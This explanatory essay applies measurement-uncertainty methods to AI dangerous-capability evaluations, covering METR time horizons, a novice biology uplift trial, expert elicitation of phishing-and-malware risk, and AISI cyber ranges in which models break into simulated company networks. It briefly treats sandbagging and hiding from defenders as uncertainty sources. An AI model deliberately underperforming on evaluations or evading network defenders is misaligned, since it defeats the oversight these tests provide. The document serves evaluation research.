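The comparison with radiocarbon dating makes AI testing look more reliable than it is, for two reasons. First, tree rings can often be dated to the exact year, while METR's task lengths can be off by a factor of 3 or 4. Second, the radiocarbon curve is based on the history of the atmosphere, which will not change, while the AI curve depends on which tasks METR happened to collect and on how current models learn. For a new kind of model, 25-minute tasks might be much harder than 5-minute ones.

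### When models outrun the longest tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. If a model solves nearly everything, a horizon of 30 hours and one of 300 fit the results almost equally well. Opus 4.6 was already close to this situation. Its fitted curve falls to 20% success only at tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Most of the lower half of the curve was therefore extrapolation, which is why the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

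An experiment on other tasks shows how far an extrapolated horizon can move. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measured how well Astra does on 37 benchmarks without writing out its reasoning first. Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on ten of the benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. The fitted curve gave Astra a horizon of 150 minutes. When the analysts added invented longer tasks to the data, leaving Astra's answers to the real questions unchanged, the horizon fell to about 19 minutes.

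The relation between task length and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight line should continue beyond 30 hours, and a line fitted to today's tasks cannot show where it will bend. If there is another stretch between, say, 50 and 500 hours where difficulty barely rises with length, a small improvement in ability will produce a large jump in the horizon, which readers may mistake for a breakthrough in AI. If difficulty instead starts to rise faster with length, steady progress will look like a slowdown.

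Radiocarbon laboratories also lack good standards for the oldest samples. The continuous tree-ring record goes back about 14,000 years. For older samples, the calibration curve relies on cave deposits, corals and lake sediments, with wider uncertainties, and it stops at about 55,000 years. When a sample has too little carbon-14 left to measure reliably, the laboratory reports only that it is older than a certain age. AI evaluators could similarly report only a minimum horizon, in hours, for a model that has nearly exhausted a test. That would be enough to show that the model has crossed a threshold well inside the tested range, but a test that ends at 30 hours could not show whether it has crossed a threshold of 100.

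The 80% horizon partly avoids this problem, since Opus 4.6's was just over an hour, well within the range of METR's tasks. But it was more sensitive than the 50% horizon to the choice of curve, and for weaker models it often falls in the flat stretch. With a slope like Opus 4.6's, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so any model with a 50% horizon between roughly 20 minutes and 5 hours would have an 80% horizon in that stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes.

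The more direct remedy is to build longer tasks and time people on them, which is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people each do 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design. Even with two attempts per task, the standard uncertainty in each task's length would be a factor of about 1.7, based on Barry's estimate of the spread between people. The new tasks would also soon be too short, because at the current doubling time, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be followed about seven months later by one with a 108-hour horizon.

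Human working time may stop being a useful standard. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. On an optimization task, people and models can keep improving their solutions for as long as they work, so if a model's solution is better than every person's, no measured human working time corresponds to it. An evaluator could still rank such models by the quality of their solutions, but would need another way to place a capability threshold on that ranking.

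## From test performance to harm in the world

A time horizon of 27 hours describes how well a model does on METR's tasks. Capability thresholds concern events outside the test, such as a novice creating a known biological threat or an AI system breaking into hardened networks. An evaluator therefore needs a second conversion, from test performance to real effects, which is a question of construct validity. Medical laboratories face a narrower version of the same problem and have a practical test for it.

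### Commutability

Laboratories check their instruments with reference materials, many of them processed for storage. An instrument may respond differently to the processed material than to a patient's blood, even if both contain the same amount of the substance being measured. A reference material is commutable if equal amounts of the substance in the material and in routine samples produce the same response in different measuring systems (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025, *Commutability study on three CRMs*).

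Ordinary products can fail this requirement. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared the readings of five portable glucose meters with those of a laboratory analyzer, using three kinds of control material. Whole-blood samples that the researchers prepared were commutable on three or four of the five meters, depending on the concentration. Commercial control materials and pooled human serum either failed or gave inconclusive results on all five. A hospital that checks its meters with a material that fails could reject an accurate meter or keep an inaccurate one.

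A common test for commutability starts with routine samples, which the laboratory measures by two different procedures. It plots one set of results against the other, fits a line, and calculates the range in which a further routine sample should fall 95% of the time:

y = a + bx ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/S)

Here x and y are the results of the two procedures, a and b are the intercept and slope of the line, and s is the scatter of the samples around it. The number of samples is n, their average x is m, S is the sum of their squared distances from m, and t is a factor of about 2 from statistical tables. A reference material that falls inside the range counts as commutable. In *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements*, the routine samples were 30 nasal swabs. Two candidate standards fell inside the range, but serum at the higher of two concentrations fell well outside.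 One weakness of the test is that noisy procedures widen the range and make it easier to pass.

For AI tests, the two procedures could be timing skilled people on a task and running a model on it. METR's calibration curve relates the two for benchmark tasks, and those tasks are commutable if real tasks follow the same curve. A model that solves half of the four-hour benchmark tasks should also solve half of the four-hour tasks in real jobs. If it solves only a fifth of the real tasks, its horizon is wrong for real work, even if METR measured it precisely.

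Linsinger and colleagues point out that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of procedures. Similarly, a set of tasks might be commutable for an AI agent working alone but not for a novice who asks the same model for advice. Nobody seems to have done a formal commutability study of a dangerous-capability test. One obstacle is that the routine samples would be real attacks. In biology, the nearest substitute is to give people harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind and see whether an AI model helps them.

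### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this type, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

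Four people with AI access completed all three, as did five people without it. The table shows this result and later estimates from a statistical model.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | Probability that AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | |
| Three core tasks, modeled | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 78% |
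| A typical task of this kind, modeled | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 85.5% |

The first row depends on only nine people who succeeded. If three more people had succeeded with AI, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The Bayesian method for small tests gives a 37% probability that AI access raised the completion rate at all and a 7% probability that it at least doubled the rate. This result could leave both someone who expected no uplift and someone who expected a large one with the same opinion as before.

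The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The actual rate in the internet group was 6.6%. At that rate, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling requires about 350 people per group by the standard formula.

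The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. Because they did this after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. But they published the estimates as distributions, with a plotted curve for each, so readers can calculate exceedance probabilities. OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires "meaningful" assistance to novices. If this meant doubling their success rate on a typical task, a lognormal distribution fitted to the interval in the last row gives a probability of about 13% that the models of mid-2025 provided that much help. If a 50% increase were enough, the probability would be 41%. An evaluator would need to know what OpenAI means by "meaningful" to choose between these figures.

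Task completion is also a coarse measure when few people finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step than of the group without AI access. For each task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI access helped people get further. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. These results suggest that the models do help novices, but less than one would expect given that the best models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks.

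The participants' records may help explain the gap. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, so better-trained users might have gained more.

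Studies done only on paper or on a computer can produce very different results from laboratory trials. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from a Washington think tank, cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who only had the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would mean 34% of the AI group did. In the laboratory trial, the corresponding odds ratio was 0.78. CSIS gives no interval for the 4.7, so an evaluator would have to go back to the study before entering it in an uncertainty budget.

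*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured uplift on eight biology benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with a technical background and programming experience did longer tasks, typically one each. The first group's results reflect only ten people, however many questions they answered. Hands-on studies are rarer. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones, including one by Anthropic, as pilots that were short, had at most ten participants, or both.

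All the models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences. An evaluator who wants a distribution for a current model has to shift the trial's distribution upward, but there are no trial data for estimating how far.

### Asking experts what a score is worth

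Without trials, one can ask experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, began with a model of one type of crime, in which a gang sends targeted phishing emails to a large company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or money. The model has six parts, which multiply to give the expected damage in a year:

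damage = N × k × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × D

N is the number of gangs, k the number of attempts each makes per year, and D the damage from a successful attack. The three probabilities are for getting in by phishing (p₁), creating and deploying the malware (p₂), and achieving the gang's aims once the malware is running (p₃). Murray and colleagues asked only about p₂. Professional forecasters had put it at 25% for a gang without an AI model.

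They chose five of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Then they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a given exercise was the hardest an AI model could solve, and to estimate p₂ for a gang with access to that model. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write an estimate, five to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise it. The table shows the revised estimates for four of the exercises.

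| Hardest exercise solved | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

For an AI model that can solve Just Another Pickle Jail but nothing harder, Group A's average estimate of p₂ is 58%. If the other five factors stay the same, the expected damage is 2.3 times what it would be without AI. Group B's average of 33% makes it 1.3 times. The groups differed this much even though all the experts had the same information about the model and most estimated p₂ within a few points of the others in their group.

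Some of the agreement within the groups came from the discussion. Before the discussion, the estimates for this exercise were 55%, 40% and 60% in group A, and 35% and 32% in group B. The discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 percentage points to 25. The uncertainty budget therefore depends on how independent the revised estimates are. If all five were independent, the standard uncertainty of their average would be about 6 points. If each group effectively contributed a single opinion, it would be about 13.

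The groups disagreed about commutability, though they did not use the term. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B considered the puzzles too isolated to represent malware development, where many problems interact, and thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that adding more puzzles won't settle the disagreement, and that researchers should build tests closer to the real activity or measure uplift directly.

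Their pilot study had seven experts who answered every question, but it excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood the task. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with every exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. The experts also asked whether the model had to solve an exercise once or reliably, and how long the gang had. For a model that solves all of Cybench, their estimates of p₂ ranged from 40% to 65%. A still stronger model would get the same estimate, so this conversion, like METR's, stops working when no tasks are hard enough to challenge the models.

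Each expert in the pilot gave one number per exercise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead asks each expert for a best guess and a confidence interval for every parameter in a risk model, at each of five levels of AI capability. The experts estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again. The intervals make it possible to give each parameter a distribution, but a risk model with 30 parameters needs 150 estimates from every expert in each round.

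Such estimates are hard to check, but the laboratory trial provided one opportunity. Before the results were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did, which is within statistical error of the prediction, but only four of the 77 in the AI group did, far fewer than predicted. The forecasters overestimated how much the models would help novices, which gives some support to group B, although in a different field.

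### Twelve attacks on one network

AISI has tried to make its cyber tests more like real attacks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that hacking puzzles lacked realism, complexity and monitoring by defenders, so the institute began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work its way through. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route in. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

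On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

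GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which puts its success rate on that network between 75% and nearly 100% by the Bayesian method for small tests. But a threshold concerns many networks, and AISI tested one. If Zero Energy is a random draw from all networks with similar defenses, the same method gives a range of 16% to 99% for the share of those networks the model can break into. Only tests on other networks would narrow that range.

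The test conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the differences that AISI disclosed. The last column of the table is a judgment about how each difference affects the result.

| Condition | In Zero Energy | In a real attack | Effect on measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Automated controls, nobody watching | A security team may notice and respond | Too high |
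| Starting point | Extra internal access through a setup error, but no passwords | Often outside the network | Too high for outside attackers |
| Network | Small, with no cloud systems or real users | Usually larger | Either way |
| Model's internet access | Off | On | Probably too low |
| Model's cyber safeguards | Off | On for the public, off for whoever steals the weights | Depends on the attacker |

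AISI says the setup error effectively gave the models a foothold from the start. Criminals often get one, for instance by phishing, so the result is still informative about the rest of the attack. To estimate the success rate for the whole attack, an evaluator would have to multiply the measured rate by the probability of getting in, as in Murray and colleagues' risk model. AISI plans to test models with and without an initial foothold separately in the next version of the range.

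The missing defenders are harder to correct for. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then escape notice 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. The two Astra models both scored 100% on Zero Energy, but their chances of escaping notice would differ by a factor of four. If the team's chance were 1% per hour, the models would escape notice 86% and 65% of the time. These hourly rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the model is always visible and doesn't try to hide. Researchers could measure real rates by asking security teams to defend a range against an AI model, and the results might change the estimate more than any further work on the success rate.

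AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not show how much more a model can do. That is right for the models' skill on ranges like this one, but it does not make 100% a floor for success against a defended company, because several of the differences in the table would make success harder. AISI says the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, but it considers that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

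Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Someone who had seen only the Zero Energy result might have expected higher scores, but the two results don't conflict, because finding a new flaw in a commercial product is a different task from moving through a company's network. The model also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which is another sign that difficulty labels can be misleading.

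### Benchmark hours and office hours

Test tasks and real tasks are easiest to compare in AI research, since AI companies use their own models at work. On November 18, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how AI agents perform in its research. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents, without human help, completed 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours.

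This figure allows a rough check of commutability. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's tests, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reach 27 hours on METR's latest tasks, about 12 times as long. The comparison is loose because the 27-hour result may come from a different model than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using.

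Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger. He compares 80% horizons and adds figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He calculates that, for matching models, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of early September, his ratios are 133 and 177. These use a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

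The 12-minute figure is believable, since converting the 2.2-hour estimate to 80% success with the same slope gives 13 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is more doubtful because Naam got it by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours, not from METR's measurements. With the same slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, ten times the longest METR has reported. METR's own 50% horizon of 27 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours, which is again about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap between benchmark and office performance is therefore real, but the conversion probably accounts for most of Naam's largest ratios.

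Part of the remaining gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code. If newcomers need three times as long for the same work, METR's 27 hours would be equivalent to 9 hours for an insider, and the gap would shrink from 12-fold to 4-fold.

Tasks that nobody could complete as written would also lower the office figures, an objection Naam discusses. They would affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of office tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With Opus 4.6's slope, this cuts the 80% horizon by 90%, but the 50% horizon by only 45%. A developer who sets a threshold for real work at 80% success would therefore first need to know what share of the tasks is impossible.

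Differences in the kind of work may explain the rest of the gap. Naam points out that benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. Udinmwen reports that even within OpenAI, the company's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so we can't assume that a factor of 12 from AI research applies to biology or crime.

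The factor may not hold for long, even within AI research. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend. If he is right, the same benchmark horizon corresponds to less and less office work, and evaluators would have to repeat the comparison for every new generation of models.

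## Combining the uncertainties into one probability

When an evaluator compares a model with a capability threshold, the choice of tasks, the calibration curve, the human working times and the elicitation all add uncertainty. The evaluator has to combine these uncertainties to find the probability that the model is above the threshold. The GUM offers a formula and a simulation method for this.

### Adding variances

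The formula is the law of propagation of uncertainty, which the chemist used for the iron in her water. JCGM (2008) gives the full version:

u² = Σ (cᵢuᵢ)² + 2 Σ rᵢⱼ(cᵢuᵢ)(cⱼuⱼ)

Here u is the combined standard uncertainty, uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input i, and cᵢ is its sensitivity coefficient. The second sum runs over all pairs of inputs, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j, from −1 to +1.

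If the inputs are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and u is the square root of the sum of squares. Components of 3 and 4 then combine to 5 instead of 7, because independent errors seldom both push the result far in the same direction. Large components dominate the sum. Adding a component one fifth the size of the largest raises the total by at most 2%, so an evaluator can estimate small components roughly but can't leave out a large one.

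Correlation can change the result a lot. The JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a laboratory connects in series after calibrating each against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Any error in the standard affects all ten resistors by the same amount, so the uncertainty of the total resistance is 1 ohm. If the ten errors were independent, it would be 0.32 ohms.

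AI evaluators can make the same mistake. Suppose they run ten benchmarks with one scaffold, and weak elicitation makes each score uncertain by 5 points. Treating the errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 1.6 points for the average score. If the scaffold is equally bad for all ten benchmarks, the uncertainty is still 5 points. The JCGM's remedy is to enter the common cause as a separate input. The evaluators would list the scaffold's effect on all ten scores as one line in the uncertainty budget, and could then treat the remaining errors as roughly independent.

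### Logarithms and Monte Carlo

Many corrections to a time horizon are factors. Better elicitation might double the horizon, and a different curve might shorten it by a fifth. The evaluator therefore multiplies:

horizon = estimate × curve factor × noise factor × elicitation factor

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum in which every sensitivity coefficient is 1. The law of propagation is then exact, so it gives the correct mean and standard deviation of the log horizon, however large the uncertainties are and whatever shape the input distributions have.

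An exceedance probability also depends on the shape of the combined distribution. A sum of several independent components of similar size is usually close to normal. The JCGM warns that the simple method may fail when one component, such as the two-humped correction for sandbagging, is far from normal and dominates the total.

For such cases, the JCGM's Supplement 1 to the GUM describes the Monte Carlo method in three stages. In the formulation stage, the evaluator defines the measurand, writes down how it depends on the inputs, and assigns a probability distribution to each input, or a joint distribution to inputs that depend on each other. In the propagation stage, a computer makes the random draws, perhaps a million of them. In the summarizing stage, the evaluator calculates an estimate, a standard uncertainty and an interval from the draws. The exceedance probability is the share of draws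 above the threshold.

When a distribution is skewed, evaluators have to choose which 95% interval to report. One option leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side. The other is the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability, which leaves different amounts on the two sides. The exceedance probability doesn't depend on this choice.

The JCGM points out that propagation and summarizing need no further knowledge about the measurement. With a million draws, the simulation error in a probability of 27% is about 0.04 percentage points. All other errors come from the formulation, where the evaluator decides what to include and how wide to make each distribution.

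### A worked budget

This illustrative example starts with a measured 50% horizon of 12 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, and an invented threshold of 16 hours. The sizes of the first three components come from METR's list of uncertainties, and the last two are assumptions. "Flat" means that all values in the range are equally probable on a logarithmic scale. Standard uncertainties are in natural-log units, where 0.10 corresponds to about 10%.

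| Component | Assumed range | Effect on best estimate | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Half to double (95%) | None | 0.35 | 29% | Resampling of test data |
| Shape of the curve | 0 to 35% shorter, flat | × 0.81 | 0.12 | 4% | Other fits to the same data |
| Noise in human times | 0 to 60% shorter, flat | × 0.63 | 0.26 | 16% | Extrapolation and judgment |
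| Elicitation | 1 to 3 times longer, flat | × 1.73 | 0.32 | 23% | Assumption |
| Threshold | Half to double (95%) | None | 0.35 | 29% | Assumption |
| Combined | | × 0.88 | 0.66 | 100% | |

This first calculation includes only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. On a log scale, the threshold is ln(16/12) = 0.288 above the estimate. The 95% range extends ln 2 = 0.693 to each side, so the standard uncertainty is 0.693/1.96 = 0.354. The threshold is therefore 0.288/0.354 = 0.81 standard uncertainties above the estimate, and a normal distribution has 21% of its probability beyond that point. The next table adds the other components in turn.

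| Components included | Best estimate | Combined standard uncertainty | Probability of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 12.0 hours | 0.35 | 21% |
| + curve and noise in human times | 6.1 hours | 0.46 | 2% |
| + elicitation | 10.6 hours | 0.56 | 23% |
| + uncertain threshold | 10.6 hours | 0.66 | 27% |

These figures use the normal approximation. An exact calculation with the flat distributions changes them by half a percentage point at most, so the formula is good enough here.

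The final probability of 27% is close to the 21% from task sampling alone, but only because a large downward correction and a large upward one nearly cancel. An evaluator who included only the corrections that METR has studied would have reported 2%.

Without the threshold's uncertainty, the 95% interval for the horizon runs from about 3.6 to 31 hours, extending 7 hours below the best estimate and more than 20 above it. A normal distribution in untransformed hours with the same relative uncertainty would give a 4% probability to a negative horizon, which is impossible.

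### The least-measured inputs matter most

The variance shares in the budget don't show how much the answer depends on judgment, because they leave out shifts in the best estimate. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Probability of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Task-sampling uncertainty halved | 24% |
| Threshold known exactly | 23% |
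| Elicitation gain of 1 to 2 times | 16% |
| Elicitation gain of 1 to 5 times | 42% |
| No shortening for noise in human times | 53% |
| 60% shortening for noise in human times | 8% |
| No separate correction for the curve | 38% |

METR would need about four times as many task families, or more than 300, to halve the task-sampling uncertainty, which would move the probability by 3 percentage points. Changing the top of the elicitation range from 2 to 5 takes no effort, and few people could refute the choice, but it moves the probability by 26 percentage points.

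The noise in the human times matters even more, because the range for its correction is wide. A simpler check by METR, which capped every task at 8 hours, shortened recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%. The shape of the distribution matters less, since replacing the flat distribution with a triangular one, which favors the middle of the same range, changes the answer by just 1 point. An evaluator should therefore focus on estimating the size of the correction rather than on choosing a distribution.

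The budget also treats the curve and the noise as independent, which is doubtful. When METR corrected for noise under four different curves, the horizon fell by 36 to 39% for three of them but by only 6% for the curve with a common slope, which had given a shorter horizon before the correction. The two corrections overlap, so the budget partly counts the same error twice. Its estimate of 6.1 hours after both corrections is lower than any of METR's four results on the full task set. Dropping the separate curve correction raises the probability to 38%.

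Choosing which components to include is another judgment. The budget has no line for people who gave up on a task, although ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that accounting for them would lengthen horizons by 28 to 47%. If this correction can be multiplied by the others, the probability becomes 44%. Someone who wanted a low or a high figure could get it by choosing which defensible corrections to include. Evaluators can guard against this by deciding on the list before they see the model's results.

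### When the threshold is uncertain

A legal limit for iron is exact, even if toxicologists are unsure how much iron is harmful. A regulator could likewise set a capability threshold at exactly 16 hours on a named set of tasks. The budget would then not need its last row. But most developers describe their thresholds by what attackers or researchers could do. If an evaluator translates such a description into 16 hours, the calculation should include the uncertainty in that translation.

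The quantity of interest is then the difference between the log horizon, ln H, and the log threshold, ln T. Its variance is

u²(ln H − ln T) = u²(ln H) + u²(ln T) − 2r·u(ln H)·u(ln T)

With no correlation, the variances add. A positive correlation r makes the difference less uncertain. For example, suppose the people METR times are too slow by a factor of two, so every horizon is twice as long as it should be. If the evaluator set the threshold by timing the same kind of people on work like the dangerous activity, the threshold is also twice as long, and the comparison is still correct. If the 16 hours came from specialists' estimates of their own working time, the error does not cancel. Using the same method to set the threshold and measure the model therefore helps, even when both results are inaccurate.

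Uncertainty about the threshold moves the probability toward 50%. In the example, it raises the probability from 23% to 27% because the best estimate is below the threshold. It would lower the probability for a model whose best estimate is above the threshold. Vague thresholds therefore make weak models look more dangerous and strong models look safer, and an evaluator who reports only the final probability hides this effect.

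### The case against one probability

The probability depends on the distributions that the evaluator chose before seeing the evidence. For a Type B evaluation, the GUM explicitly bases the distribution on a degree of belief. Even the phrase "a gain of between 1 and 3 times" is ambiguous, and the test data can't resolve the ambiguity. The example gives 27% if all gains in that range are equally probable on a logarithmic scale, and 32% if they are equally probable on an ordinary scale.

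A single probability can also hide disagreement. Suppose half of the experts are sure that better elicitation would add nothing, and the other half are sure that it would triple the horizon. With the rest of the budget unchanged, the first group's probability is 5% and the second's is 59%. The average is 32%, which none of them believes. A decision-maker would want to know that the gap comes from one question about elicitation, which an experiment might answer.

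Different situations can also produce the same probability, so the number alone doesn't show how much the evaluator knows. A model with a horizon of 15 hours, known to within a standard uncertainty of 10.5%, also has a 27% probability of exceeding an exact threshold of 16 hours. For that model, the evaluator has little uncertainty left, and the estimated horizon is just below the threshold. In the worked example, the evaluator knows very little, and a month of research could move the probability to 8% or 53%.

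Some philosophers of science doubt that uncertainty always needs a number. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, examine three historical measurements of the speed of light. In 1849, Hippolyte Fizeau timed light passing through the gaps of a spinning cogwheel. He gave no uncertainty, but he repeated the measurement 28 times and varied the aperture, the brightness and the wheel's speed to see whether the result changed. Alfred Cornu improved the method in 1876 and devoted 75 pages to possible errors. He argued that each was small compared with his target precision of 0.1%, without adding them up, and reported 300,400 ± 300 kilometers per second. Beauchemin and Staley conclude that a result is useful to others because of the critical search for what could change it, whether or not that search produces a number.

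Cornu's example also shows the risk in his approach. His value is about 600 kilometers per second above the modern one, twice his stated uncertainty. Several tolerable errors can add up to an intolerable one, and even a thorough list of the sources of error does not show this. His approach still works well when the estimate is far from the threshold. If a model has a horizon of 10 minutes, doubling it for the choice of tasks and tripling it for elicitation yields only an hour. That is so far below 8 hours, the low end of the threshold's range, that a probability distribution is unnecessary.

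When the answer is close, a qualitative list leaves the decision-maker to combine the uncertainties in her head. A better response to the objections is to publish more than one number. An evaluator could report a range of probabilities, such as 8% to 53%, with the assumption behind each end. A sensitivity table like the one above lets readers find the assumption they dispute and see how much it changes the probability. The evaluator can also state what would push the probability past 50%. In the example, this happens if better elicitation would lengthen the horizon by a factor of more than 2.6, which readers can compare with their own estimate.

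It also helps to report what the evaluator measured separately from what she judged, because critics who reject the judgments can then still use the measurement. In the example, she measured a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% range of 6 to 24 hours due to the choice of tasks, and she judged the corrections and their ranges. The GUM combines both kinds of uncertainty in one sum, but the evaluator can still publish the lines separately.

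Publishing a range still requires judgment, because someone has to decide which assumptions are reasonable enough to include. If evaluators include every assumption that anyone has defended, the range may run from nearly 0% to nearly 100% and be no help. Publishing a single probability alongside the range commits evaluators to a view that others can later score against what happened.

### Metrology's own record

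Physicists and chemists have calculated uncertainties for much longer than AI evaluators, and have often underestimated them. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed this for physical constants in 1986. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the accepted value fell outside the estimate's 98% interval, when this should have happened for only 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Physicists may also be influenced by each other's results. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometers per second too low.

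In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the statistician Youden complained that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the error either had estimated. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, later tested this on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined standard uncertainty.

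| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 standard uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected for a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Large disagreements are thousands of times more common than the stated uncertainties imply. This is partly because scientists search for errors by checking whether their results are consistent, which rarely reveals an unknown effect smaller than the expected uncertainty. Other effects are so strange that scientists don't think to check for them. Bailey describes how stray currents from passing trains disturbed measurements of a particle's mass at a particle accelerator near Geneva, and nobody considered trains as a cause for the first five years.

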